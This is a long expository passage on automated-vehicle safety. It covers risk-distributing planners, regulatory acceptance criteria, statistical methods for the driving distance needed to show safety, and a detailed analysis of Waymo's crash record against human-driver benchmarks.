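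Again, the other road users did not react to the ego vehicle. The researchers also set the uncertainty by hand, multiplying the spread of the ego vehicle's predicted movement, because models of what other drivers expect are still at an early stage. Every road user in a scenario got the same level of uncertainty, so the simulation never included the case that motivates the method, in which one driver can see the ego vehicle and another cannot. The severity model behaved so differently when applied from the other road users' perspective that the researchers partly kept the ego vehicle's version. They expect a better model to make the risks more unequal.

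*A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) scores trajectories by how well they fit each affected party's reasons, such as comfort or legal compliance, rather than by risk alone. It also adds a balance term that discourages ignoring any party. The framework works as a layer on top of an existing planner, so a developer could use it without replacing the planner's cost function.

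### Dependence on harm estimates and perception

A planner distributes risk using its own estimates, so errors in those estimates make the distribution less fair. In Geisslinger's crash data, collisions on the driver's side of a car appeared more harmful than those on the other side, only because the driver's seat is always occupied and the other seats often are not. Without a correction, the planner would have given passengers less protection. Geisslinger made the model symmetrical, but an automated car still cannot tell how many people are in another vehicle or where they sit.

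Small errors in perception can matter even more. Suppose the car will pass 0.6 metres from a cyclist, and the error in its prediction of her sideways position is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15 centimetres. The chance that she is far enough over to be hit is about 3 in 100,000. With a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, it is about 130 in 100,000, more than 40 times as high. A planner with a better sensor could therefore reach a different decision with the same ethical weights.

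Geisslinger's planner accounts only for uncertainty about how road users will move, not about whether the car has detected and located them correctly. If the sensors miss a cyclist, the planner leaves that cyclist's risk out of its calculation and gives them no share of protection. If the sensors miss some groups of people more often than others, the planner will treat those groups worse, even though its cost function includes no personal characteristics.

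### Use in real vehicles

In February 2023, the Technical University of Munich, where Geisslinger's group worked, announced plans to test the planner in traffic on its research vehicle EDGAR (TUM, 2023). Geisslinger's dissertation, submitted that October, still listed this as future work. One obstacle was speed, because the risk and responsibility calculations added 145% to the time needed for each trajectory. On one laptop processor core, 250 candidates would take about 0.7 seconds, seven times the interval between plans. Geisslinger expected faster code and parallel processing to solve this.

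No commercial operator seems to have published a cost function that divides risk person by person. This is weak evidence that none uses one, since companies have good reason to keep their planning software secret. A planner trained end to end may also have no such function to publish.

Outsiders can try to infer the trade-offs from recorded driving. Elayan and Kontar (2026), in *Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving*, scored level 2 and level 3 vehicles in Washington, D.C., on safety, efficiency and smooth interaction with traffic. Only 0.23% of the recorded moments were Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other moment scored at least as well on all three measures and better on one. Their safety score measures how close the automated vehicle came to a conflict with a nearby road user, but not which of them would have been hurt.

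## Stating the claim to be tested and the distance it needs

A planner can minimise a carefully designed cost function and still kill more people than human drivers do, because its risk estimates may be wrong. Driving data can reveal this, but only if we first state a claim that the data could contradict. "The car puts safety first" is too vague for this, so the claim should be more like "the car is involved in fewer than one death per 100 million miles on city streets".

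### From a preference to an acceptance criterion

An acceptance criterion is the measurable condition an ADS must meet to count as acceptable. It must specify an event, a unit of exposure and a limit.

| Preference | Testable claim | What the tester counts |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer deaths than with human drivers | Fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | Deaths, miles |
| No group worse off | For each group, no more deaths per mile than with human drivers | Deaths in each group, miles |
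| Room for cyclists | Less than 1.5 metres of clearance in fewer than 1 in 10,000 passes | Close passes, all passes |

The claim about clearance is the easiest to test. About 30,000 passes with no close passes would support it with 95% confidence, and a large fleet could collect those quickly. The claim about groups is the hardest, because the system has to meet a separate benchmark for each group. If cyclists account for 2% of deaths, their benchmark is one fiftieth of the benchmark for all deaths, so testing it takes fifty times the distance.

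A utility function's indifference point implies a limit on crash risk, but that limit is a poor acceptance criterion because a car just inside it is hardly better than a parked one. Most criteria instead compare the car with human drivers.

The international standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing in the vehicle has broken, such as a sensor mistaking a shadow for an obstacle. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, explain how it separates the acceptance criterion from the validation target, which is the test result that would show that the car meets the criterion. The standard's example is an emergency braking system that sometimes brakes for no reason. The criterion is that it must not do so more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. With invented traffic figures, the steps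 are:

1. Drivers cover 600 billion km a year and have 100,000 rear-end collisions, or one every 6 million km.
2. A safety factor of 2 makes the criterion one false braking event every 12 million km.
3. The validation target, at 95% confidence, is 36 million km without such an event.

The standard allows several grounds for choosing a benchmark. A developer may argue that the system prevents more harm than it causes, that it is at least as safe as a comparable existing system, or that reducing the risk further would not be practicable. These grounds can lead to very different limits for the same car.

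### What the law requires

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 leaves the detail to a statement of safety principles, which the government must prepare. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that roads in Great Britain are safer with the vehicles than without them. The Act gives no figure for either aim.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) comes closest to giving one. (These details come from the original text, which has since been amended.) It forbids "unreasonable risk", meaning a higher overall risk to occupants and other road users than manual driving poses in comparable services and situations. The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria, taking account of accident data, the performance of carefully driven vehicles and the state of the art.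 A footnote suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion, but a manufacturer may use another measure if it can justify it.

At an average of 25 mph, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, well below the American rate of 1.09 in 2013. The equivalent rate per mile depends on speed, so a shuttle averaging 10 mph could meet the hourly figure with 1 death per 100 million miles, while a car averaging 40 mph could have no more than 0.25.

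The regulation also sets numerical requirements for particular manoeuvres. For example, at speeds up to 60 km/h the vehicle must not hit a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. Tests like this establish a basic ability but don't measure how often the vehicle fails. A car that failed one such encounter in 1,000 would pass ten test runs in a row 99% of the time.

In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The UN Regulation is binding on the countries that apply it, while the global technical regulation, which has the same technical basis, is a template that countries such as the United States and China may use. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) summarises the drafts, which require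 a manufacturer to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer must show this through a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence.

The binding text is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of it on 30 July, and it will take effect six months later unless more than a fifth of them object.

| Rules | Required level of safety | Limit on deaths |
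|---|---|---|
| UK Act | At least that of careful and competent drivers, and safer roads overall | None |
| EU regulation | No higher overall risk than comparable manual driving | Indicative, 10⁻⁷ per hour |
| UN regulations | At least that of a competent and careful driver | No single metric |

The UN texts deliberately omit a number. A co-chair of the drafting group told delegates that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on pass/fail criteria, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Britain has proposed guidance under which each manufacturer would explain how it determines the level of a competent and careful driver. Some approaches could use a model of a reference driver and others the vehicle's behaviour, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). This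 flexibility suits a technology that is still changing, but two manufacturers could meet the same legal standard with claims that nobody can compare.

An automated fleet could meet any of these overall standards and still leave one group worse off. If it prevented ten deaths among car occupants but caused five more among cyclists, its overall risk would still be lower. The EU bans automated systems from ranking people outside the vehicle below those inside, but this ban doesn't limit the death rate among people outside.

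### How far a car must drive without a death

The Poisson model connects a rate to the distance needed to test it. It assumes that events happen independently, one at a time, and that their expected number is proportional to distance. If the rate is λ per mile, the probability of exactly *k* events in *d* miles is:

P(k) = e^(−λd) × (λd)^k / k!

For no events, this is e^(−λd). A car exactly as dangerous as the benchmark therefore still has that chance of completing the test without a death. A tester who will accept at most a 5% chance of passing such a car sets e^(−λd) equal to 0.05, or in general to 1 minus the confidence level. Solving for distance gives:

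distance = −ln(1 − confidence) / rate

To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below a benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the car must drive 275 million miles without a death. That distance is 3.0, the value for 95% confidence, divided by the benchmark rate.

Kalra and Paddock, of the American research organisation RAND Corporation, made this figure famous in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used a slightly different method, treating each mile as a separate trial that the car either survives or fails, but at such low rates the two methods give the same answer. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would need 12.5 years to drive that distance. In an interview for the American Statistical Association's *Exploring the Impact of Statistics in Automated Driving Systems*, Kalra recalled that the question had stumped the field until she called a statistician, who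 found it straightforward.

If one death occurs, the tester needs the probability of no more than one death to be 5%:

e^(−λd) × (1 + λd) = 0.05

This gives λd = 4.74, so the distance rises to 435 million miles. The same method works for any number of deaths, as long as the tester fixes the number in advance. The last column below shows how often the test would pass a car twice as safe as the benchmark.

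| Deaths allowed | Distance, 95% confidence | Chance that a car with half the benchmark rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million miles | 22% |
| 1 | 435 million miles | 31% |
| 2 | 578 million miles | 39% |
| 12 | 1.8 billion miles | 82% |

The zero-death test is the shortest, but nearly four in five cars that halve the death rate would fail it. Failing it is therefore poor evidence that a car is dangerous.

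These distances also depend on the benchmark. The 1.09 figure covers all American driving in 2013, including drunk driving, whereas British law and the UN texts refer to careful and competent drivers. Kalra and Paddock note that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. If excluding those crashes lowered the death rate by 41%, the benchmark would fall to 0.64 and the death-free distance needed would rise to 466 million miles.

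The model's assumptions also need checking. One crash can kill several people, so deaths are not independent, and it is safer to count fatal crashes instead. Risk is higher at night and in rain, but this is not a problem as long as the test includes the same mix of conditions as normal service. A software fault shared by the whole fleet is more serious, because it could cause many crashes in a short time after years without any.

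### Showing that the car is better

Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a car must drive to show an improvement of a given size. Their formula compares the benchmark rate λ₀ with the car's assumed true rate λ₁:

distance = λ₁ × ((z₁ + z₂) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

Here z₁ is 1.645 for 95% confidence, and z₂ is 0 for 50% power or 0.842 for 80% power. Power is the chance that the test detects that a car is better when it really is.

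| Aim, with a benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | Distance |
|---|---|
| Estimate the death rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles |
| Show a 20% improvement, 50% power | 5 billion miles |
| Show a 20% improvement, 80% power | 11 billion miles |
| Show a 5% improvement, 80% power | 215 billion miles |

The hypothetical hundred cars would take about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. The distance needed depends on the inverse square of the gap between the two rates, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the distance.

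Kalra and Paddock's formula relies on an approximation that works well only when the test produces dozens of deaths. For a car that halves the death rate, the formula gives 1.1 billion miles at 80% power, while the exact Poisson calculation gives 1.8 billion (last row of the earlier table). Developers who expect large improvements should use the exact calculation.

Even the exact distances are optimistic, because they are calculated as if the human death rate were known and fixed. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and Kalra and Paddock expected it to keep changing. Crashes and injuries are much more common than deaths, so the distances for them are shorter. Showing a 20% improvement would take 161 million miles for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes. But many of these events go unreported, so the human benchmarks for them are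 less certain.

Testing a weaker claim takes less driving. Suppose the public would accept a car that is up to 20% more dangerous than human drivers, and the car is in fact 20% safer. The gap between the acceptable and actual rates is then twice as wide, and the distance needed falls from 11 billion miles to 2.8 billion. Whether this claim is reasonable to test is an ethical question, because it means accepting some chance of extra deaths to get an earlier answer.

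Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before release. Their reasoning still holds for a small test fleet. Commercial fleets are now much larger, so they can cover the required miles in fewer years, but the number of miles required is the same. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft technical specification which suggests that level 3 systems need about as much real-world test driving as level 2 systems. That may be a sensible amount to plan for, but it cannot support the stronger safety claim needed for a level 3 car, which has no driver watching the road.

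### Starting from a prior belief

All of these calculations ignore what engineers knew before the test. Bayesian inference includes it by starting with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible rates, and updating it with the data. For Poisson events, the convenient choice is a gamma distribution with two parameters, *a* and *b*. After *k* deaths in *d* miles, the updated distribution is also a gamma:

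prior: gamma(a, b), with a mean rate of a / b
updated: gamma(a + k, b + d), with a mean rate of (a + k) / (b + d)

The prior thus has the same effect as earlier driving in which *a* deaths occurred over *b* miles. Suppose a cautious analyst's prior is equivalent to one death in 100 million miles, and an optimistic analyst's is equivalent to one death in 400 million. The table shows how sure each would be that the car's death rate is below 1.09 per 100 million miles.

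| Evidence | Cautious prior | Optimistic prior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 98.7% |
| 50 million miles, no deaths | 81% | 99.3% |
| 50 million miles, 1 death | 49% | 95.6% |
| 1 billion miles, 5 deaths | 98.0% | 99.8% |

The optimist is more than 95% confident in the claim before the car has driven a mile, and she remains so even after one death in 50 million miles, which is nearly twice the human rate. With so few events, her conclusion depends mostly on her prior. After a billion miles, the two analysts nearly agree.

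Priors are still legitimate, because engineers learn something from design reviews and track tests, and ignoring it wastes evidence. But a regulator who sees only "99.3% probability" cannot tell how much of that figure came from driving, so a developer should also publish the probability before any driving data is included and the result under a sceptical prior.

### Assuming the worst prior

Most engineers couldn't justify the whole shape of a gamma distribution, but they might be able to defend a single statement, such as being 90% sure that the car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. Conservative Bayesian inference, a method from software reliability research, needs only that statement. Of all the priors consistent with it, the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the car.

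Take that 90% belief and a benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The aim is to become 95% sure that the car is no worse than the benchmark, using miles without a death. The worst prior puts all its probability at two points:

- It puts 90% at 0.109, the highest rate the belief allows for a good car. A lower rate would make a death-free record more likely and so help the car's case.
- It puts the other 10% just above 1.09, where a car is barely unacceptable and therefore hardest to tell from an acceptable one.

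The odds that the car is acceptable start at 9 to 1. Each death-free mile improves them, because a clean record is likelier at the lower rate. With *d* in hundreds of millions of miles:

odds after d = 9 × e^((1.09 − 0.109)d)

A probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so *d* = ln(19/9) / 0.981 = 0.76, or 76 million miles. This is just over a quarter of the 275 million needed without a prior. If the engineers were only 50% sure at the start, the distance would be 300 million miles, slightly more than the ordinary test requires.

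If one death occurs in the 76 million miles, the guaranteed confidence is 17% instead of 95%, assuming the car's death rate cannot be below a hundredth of the human rate. The engineers have to state such a lower limit once a death has occurred. Without it, the worst prior could put all their initial confidence on a rate of zero, which the death would rule out, leaving a guaranteed confidence of zero.

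The method is useful because it shows how much the result depends on the initial belief, but it does not supply that belief. If the 90% reflects only the development team's optimism, the shorter distance is not real evidence. The two-point prior is also artificial, since nobody believes that a car must have one of exactly two death rates, so the result is a guaranteed minimum rather than a best estimate.

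### Software updates, new cities and new vehicles

Developers rarely leave a car unchanged for 275 million miles. In the American Statistical Association's interviews, statistician Feng Guo says that every new software version effectively puts a new system on the road. A small change to how the car predicts cyclists could make it drive worse at every junction without affecting how it drives on an empty highway.

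Suppose a fleet drives 200 million miles without a death, receives an update, and then drives another 20 million, again without a death. If all the miles count, the 95% upper limit on the death rate is 3.0/2.2, or 1.4 per 100 million miles. If only the new miles count, it is 15. The appropriate limit is probably between the two, and a developer can make explicit how much the earlier miles should count by arguing for a maximum on how much worse the update could be.

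| Claim about the update | Old miles counted | Upper limit, deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| No increase in the death rate | 200 million | 1.4 |
| At most twice the old rate | 100 million | 2.5 |
| At most ten times the old rate | 20 million | 7.5 |
| No limit | 0 | 15 |

Counting half the old miles thus amounts to claiming that the update at most doubled the risk. Fatal crashes are too rare to check this, so the evidence has to come from other methods, such as replaying old drives with the new software or comparing the rates of more common events before and after the update.

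Moving to a new city changes the mix of conditions. If the old city had wide, dry streets and the new one has trams and snow, the developer can give more weight to old miles in conditions both cities share, but has no old miles with trams to reweight. A new vehicle may brake differently or have its sensors at another height, even if it runs the same software.

Road conditions can also change while the car stays the same. *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (Poddey, Brade and colleagues, 2019) argues that statistical evidence needs a representative sample, which is very hard to obtain from an environment that keeps producing new situations. The paper concludes that developers cannot validate such a system permanently. The EU regulation helps with record-keeping by requiring the vehicle to store the software version with each recorded event, such as a collision.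 To calculate an event rate for each version, the operator also needs the miles driven with it.

### Checking the data again and again

A test with 95% confidence has a 5% chance of passing a car that is only as safe as the benchmark. This holds if the tester chooses the distance in advance and checks the results once, but in practice developers watch them accumulate.

Suppose a developer plans to stop at 275 million miles if there are no deaths. One death occurs, so she continues to 435 million, the correct distance for a test that allowed one death from the start. If a second occurs before then, she continues to 578 million. This gives a car no safer than the benchmark three chances to pass, so its overall chance of passing can exceed 5%, even though each step looks like a proper 95% test.

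| Planned stopping points | Chance of passing a car no safer than the benchmark |
|---|---|
| 275 million miles only | 5.0% |
| 275 or 435 million | 7.6% |
| 275, 435 or 578 million | 9.4% |

If she could keep extending the test indefinitely, such a car would eventually pass. It would also eventually pass if she restarted the count after each death on the grounds that an update had fixed the fault. Even if none of the updates made any difference, a fleet at the benchmark rate would need to drive an average of 1.7 billion miles to complete a run of 275 million miles without a death.

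One remedy is to divide the 5% among the planned checks. With two checks at 2.5% each, the developer needs 338 million miles with no deaths or 511 million with one. A sequential test goes further and allows her to check every day. It compares how well two rates explain the data, here the benchmark and half the benchmark, and stops when the lower rate explains them 20 times as well:

(1/2)^k × e^(λ₀d/2) ≥ 20

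The chance that a car at the benchmark rate ever reaches this point is at most one in 20, however often the developer checks the results. The car passes after 550 million miles without a death, and each death adds 127 million miles. A car with half the benchmark rate would need 1.8 billion miles on average, about as many as in the fixed test that allows 12 deaths.

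## Comparing a deployed fleet with human drivers

Waymo's commercial fleet has now driven far enough for some of these tests. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes its crash counts and mileage, and in September 2026 it updated its comparison with human drivers on surface streets, meaning all roads except freeways.

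### Waymo's record to June 2026

The table compares the number of Waymo cars in each kind of crash with the number expected if human drivers had driven the same distance in the same places. The counts are calculated from Waymo's published reductions. The intervals use the exact Poisson method and do not include uncertainty in the human rates.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
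|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 13 | 288 | 95% | 92% to 98% |

An injury to anyone counts, whether inside or outside the Waymo car.

Waymo updates these figures regularly, so the sequential test is the right one to apply. For serious injuries and deaths, the data are about 500 billion times as likely if Waymo's rate is half the human rate than if the two rates are equal, and the test requires a ratio of only 20. Chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the gap. The serious objections concern the human rates and how Waymo's crashes are matched to them.

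The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404, and in 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with an expected 169. Nearly half of the fleet's injury crashes were front-to-rear.

### The Insurance Institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with the crash reports that ADS operators must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator. They removed duplicates, incidents off public roads, and cases where a person was driving. They then read the remaining 736 reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had carried no expensive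 sensors or company name.

They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved driverless Waymo cars. Over 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, that is 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. The results by city vary widely. (The intervals in the table are exact Poisson calculations from the published counts.)

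| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 million | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% | −84% to −66% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 million | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% | −58% to −4% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 million | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% | −89% to −37% |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 million | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% | −87% to +274% |

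The Austin result is based on two crashes, so it is compatible with a wide range of true crash rates. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there, with 84% fewer injury crashes than expected of human drivers.

The overall figure also combines cities in different proportions for human drivers and Waymo, with Los Angeles accounting for 41% of the human miles but only 10% of Waymo's. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city makes little difference, lowering the overall human rate from 4.06 to 3.84 and the reduction to 67%.

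### Why the two results differ

Waymo's 82% is for injury crashes, while the 68% includes crashes that only damaged property. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found 0.28 per million miles, 81% fewer than the 1.49 for human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by Waymo's own researchers using a much smaller data set, also reported a smaller reduction for police-reported crashes (55%) than for injury crashes (80%).

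The near-perfect agreement on injuries is partly a coincidence, because Waymo's underlying rates, 0.67 for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers, are both about two and a half times those of Teoh and colleagues. Waymo counts any alleged injury, whereas Teoh and colleagues usually left out crashes in which someone complained of pain but then left the scene. For human drivers, Waymo also adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes and gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars do most of their driving.

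In San Francisco the choice of benchmark changes the answer dramatically.

| San Francisco comparison | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, all police-reportable crashes | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Teoh and colleagues, injury crashes | 0.31 | 1.27 | −76% |
| Waymo, injury crashes | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |

Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that the 35% might reflect inconsistent police reporting, and the human data support this. In the San Francisco area, 53% of police-reported crashes involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix. The police around San Francisco probably record fewer minor crashes, since drivers there are unlikely to have so few. Arizona's lower damage threshold for reports, $300 against California's $1,000, explains some of the difference. The area also matters, because Teoh and colleagues' human rate covers Oakland and other surrounding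 places, while Waymo's cars mostly drove in San Francisco itself during the study.

Waymo's injury rate varies little between its five cities, from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 to 6.71. A headline such as "90% safer in San Francisco" therefore largely reflects the human benchmark for that city.

### What can be concluded about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes, because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. It counts three crashes with a serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal. Waymo adds a crash to that category only once it has the police report, so the number could rise.

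The count includes crashes regardless of fault. If a speeding driver hits a Waymo car waiting at a red light and dies, the crash is included in Waymo's total. The human benchmark also includes every vehicle in a fatal crash, whoever caused it, so leaving out only the crashes that Waymo's cars did not cause would bias the comparison in the company's favour. Waymo does leave out crashes in which nothing touched its car or the car was legally parked, to match how police databases count vehicles.

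Teoh and colleagues' data allow a rough test. In their four urban areas, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate is higher than the 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles used in the distance formula, mainly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash and excludes freeways. At that rate, human-driven vehicles would be involved in fatal crashes about six times over 271.3 million miles.

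| Fatal crashes among Waymo's three | Chance of so few at the human rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 6% |
| 3 | 15% |

Zero or one fatal crash would be good evidence of a lower rate, while two or three would be inconclusive. This test may favour Waymo, because its cars drove on slower streets. In the IIHS study, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. If the right human rate for those streets were half as high, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 5% chance of no fatal crashes.

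The data thus show that Waymo's cars are in far fewer crashes that kill or seriously injure someone. They do not yet show whether deaths alone are reduced, or by how much. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) likewise describes fatal crashes as too rare for a direct comparison.

### Deciding which crashes count

ADS operators report contacts that few human drivers would tell anyone about, and federal rules required this reporting until June 2025. Waymo's record over 50 million miles looks much worse or much better than that of human drivers, depending on which of these contacts count as crashes.

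| Waymo crashes included | Number | Per million miles | Compared with the human 4.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every crash reported to the regulator | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Police-reportable or maybe | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Clearly police-reportable | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The top row is unfair to Waymo because it compares crashes as minor as scratches with human crashes reported to the police. The other two rows depend on judgements about accounts that the companies wrote, often with parts redacted. Federal records provide one check on these judgements. They note police involvement in 16% of the crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged not reportable, 42% of those judged possibly reportable and 68% of those judged clearly reportable. Because the "not reportable" group is so large, these percentages imply about 180 crashes with police involvement across all operators, slightly more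 than the 159 in the study. The total therefore looks about right, even if many individual judgements were wrong.

A simpler mistake is to compare crashed vehicles with crashes. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. The crash rate is one per 200 miles, but the rate of crashed vehicles is one per 100 miles. An ADS operator counts its own crashed vehicles, so the second rate is the fair comparison. American police reports cover about 1.8 vehicles per crash. Counting human crashes instead of crashed vehicles would therefore cut the human rate from 4.06 to about 2.3 and Waymo's advantage from 68% to 43%.

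### Correcting for unreported crashes

Human drivers fail to report many crashes, which makes them look safer than they are. The standard correction is:

corrected human rate = police-reported rate / (1 − share unreported)

Waymo uses a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Its human benchmark, corrected for this, is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so the police-reported rate is 3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56. The table shows how the assumed unreported share affects the comparison with Waymo's own rate of 0.67.

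| Share of human injury crashes unreported | Human rate | Rate ratio | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.56 | 0.26 | 74% |
| 15% | 3.02 | 0.22 | 78% |
| 32% | 3.77 | 0.18 | 82% |
| 50% | 5.13 | 0.13 | 87% |

Correcting for unreported crashes adds eight percentage points to the reduction, which is large even without the correction. The national estimate of underreporting may not fit every city, and Waymo's published intervals do not include this uncertainty. The correction matters much more for crashes that only damage property. Waymo cites an estimate that 60% of these go unreported, and correcting for that would multiply the human rate by 2.5. Waymo makes no correction for airbag crashes or serious injuries, which probably biases those comparisons slightly against its cars.

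### Matching roads, districts and hours

Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than surface streets. Waymo found that the human fatal-crash rate in the 50 largest US urban areas was 2.3 times as high on surface streets as on freeways. Including freeway driving in the human benchmark would therefore make a fleet that stays on surface streets look worse than it is. For the same reason, Waymo's surface-street results cannot be extended to freeways.

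Location matters even more. Drivers on surface streets in Memphis were in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often per mile as drivers in Boston. Rates also vary within a city, so Waymo weights the human rate in each small area by the share of its own miles driven there:

matched human rate = Σ (fleet's share of miles in the area) × (human crash rate in the area)

Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles in the city centre and two in the suburbs, and drive a quarter of their miles in the centre. Their citywide rate is three. A fleet that drives three-quarters of its miles in the centre should be compared with a rate of five, which human drivers would have with the same mix of miles. If the fleet has three crashes per million miles, it looks average against the citywide rate, but its crash rate is 40% lower than that of human drivers with the same mix. For a fleet that drives only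 in the suburbs, a comparison with the citywide rate would be too favourable.

Time of day affects the comparison in the same way. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, used traffic data to estimate human crash rates by hour for four counties. Between midnight and 4 am, the rates were 2 to 4.8 times the overall average on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times on weekends. The overnight share of driving is about four times as large for Waymo's fleet as for human drivers.

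Scanlon and colleagues then matched the benchmark to Waymo's first 127 million miles by place, hour and day.

| Outcome | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 77% to 88% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 86% | 80% to 93% |
| Serious injury or death | 90% | 78% to 100% |

People driving in the same places and at the same times as Waymo's cars would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver. Without matching for place and time, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would therefore be between 69% and 75%. The matching is sound in principle, but it favors Waymo, and Waymo's own researchers designed it. The IIHS study did not match for hour or district and still found a large reduction.

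### Choosing the drivers and vehicles

The average car on the road is older than a Waymo car and has fewer safety features, so comparing the two attributes some of the benefit of a newer vehicle to the software. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, tested for this effect using liability claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. It had 88% and 86% fewer property-damage claims, respectively. Vehicle age therefore explains very little of the difference, at least for claims about harm to other people and their property.

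The average-driver benchmark includes driving by people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Streetsblog USA objected that this is too low a standard, and Teoh and colleagues agree that outperforming the average driver does not make a fleet "safe". British law and the UN regulations both refer to a careful and competent driver. Waymo replies that the average driver is the right benchmark for measuring its effect on present-day roads, and that nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive.

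Both points are fair. Careful drivers would need an injury-crash rate below 18% of the average to match Waymo's. That seems unlikely, but no published mileage data can rule it out.

### Empty cars and missing harms

A Waymo car on its way to collect a passenger has no occupants who could be injured. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved empty cars. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined how empty cars affect crash severity, using driverless crashes from all operators that were severe enough to involve an airbag, a tow or a significant injury. Someone was hurt in 44% of the crashes with an occupied ADS vehicle and 14% of those with an empty one, compared with 66% of similar human crashes. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap in severity between automated and human crashes.

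Jang's figures give a rough upper estimate of the effect when applied to Waymo's record. If every car had been occupied and the injury share had risen from the overall 28% to 44%, Waymo's injury rate would be about 1.05 per million miles, still 72% below the human benchmark. The estimate is uncertain because cars with passengers may use different routes and drive at different times. Waymo convincingly replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are down by just as much.

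Hawkins (2026) reported in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. A car that stops in front of an ambulance may cause serious harm without a collision, and Waymo's comparison would not include that harm. Waymo answers that crashes into its stopped cars do count, which is true but doesn't address a blocked ambulance when nothing collides. Quartz (2026) reported the further objection that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

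Waymo also pools data from every software version since it began driverless service. This could hide a recent deterioration, but the published figures suggest an improvement. In the first 71.1 million miles, Waymo recorded 34 crashes with an airbag deployment, or 0.48 per million miles. In the next 200 million miles, it recorded 46, or 0.23 per million. The rate roughly halved if Waymo's definition of these crashes stayed the same, although the newer miles also include more driving in Austin and Atlanta.

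### Other operators

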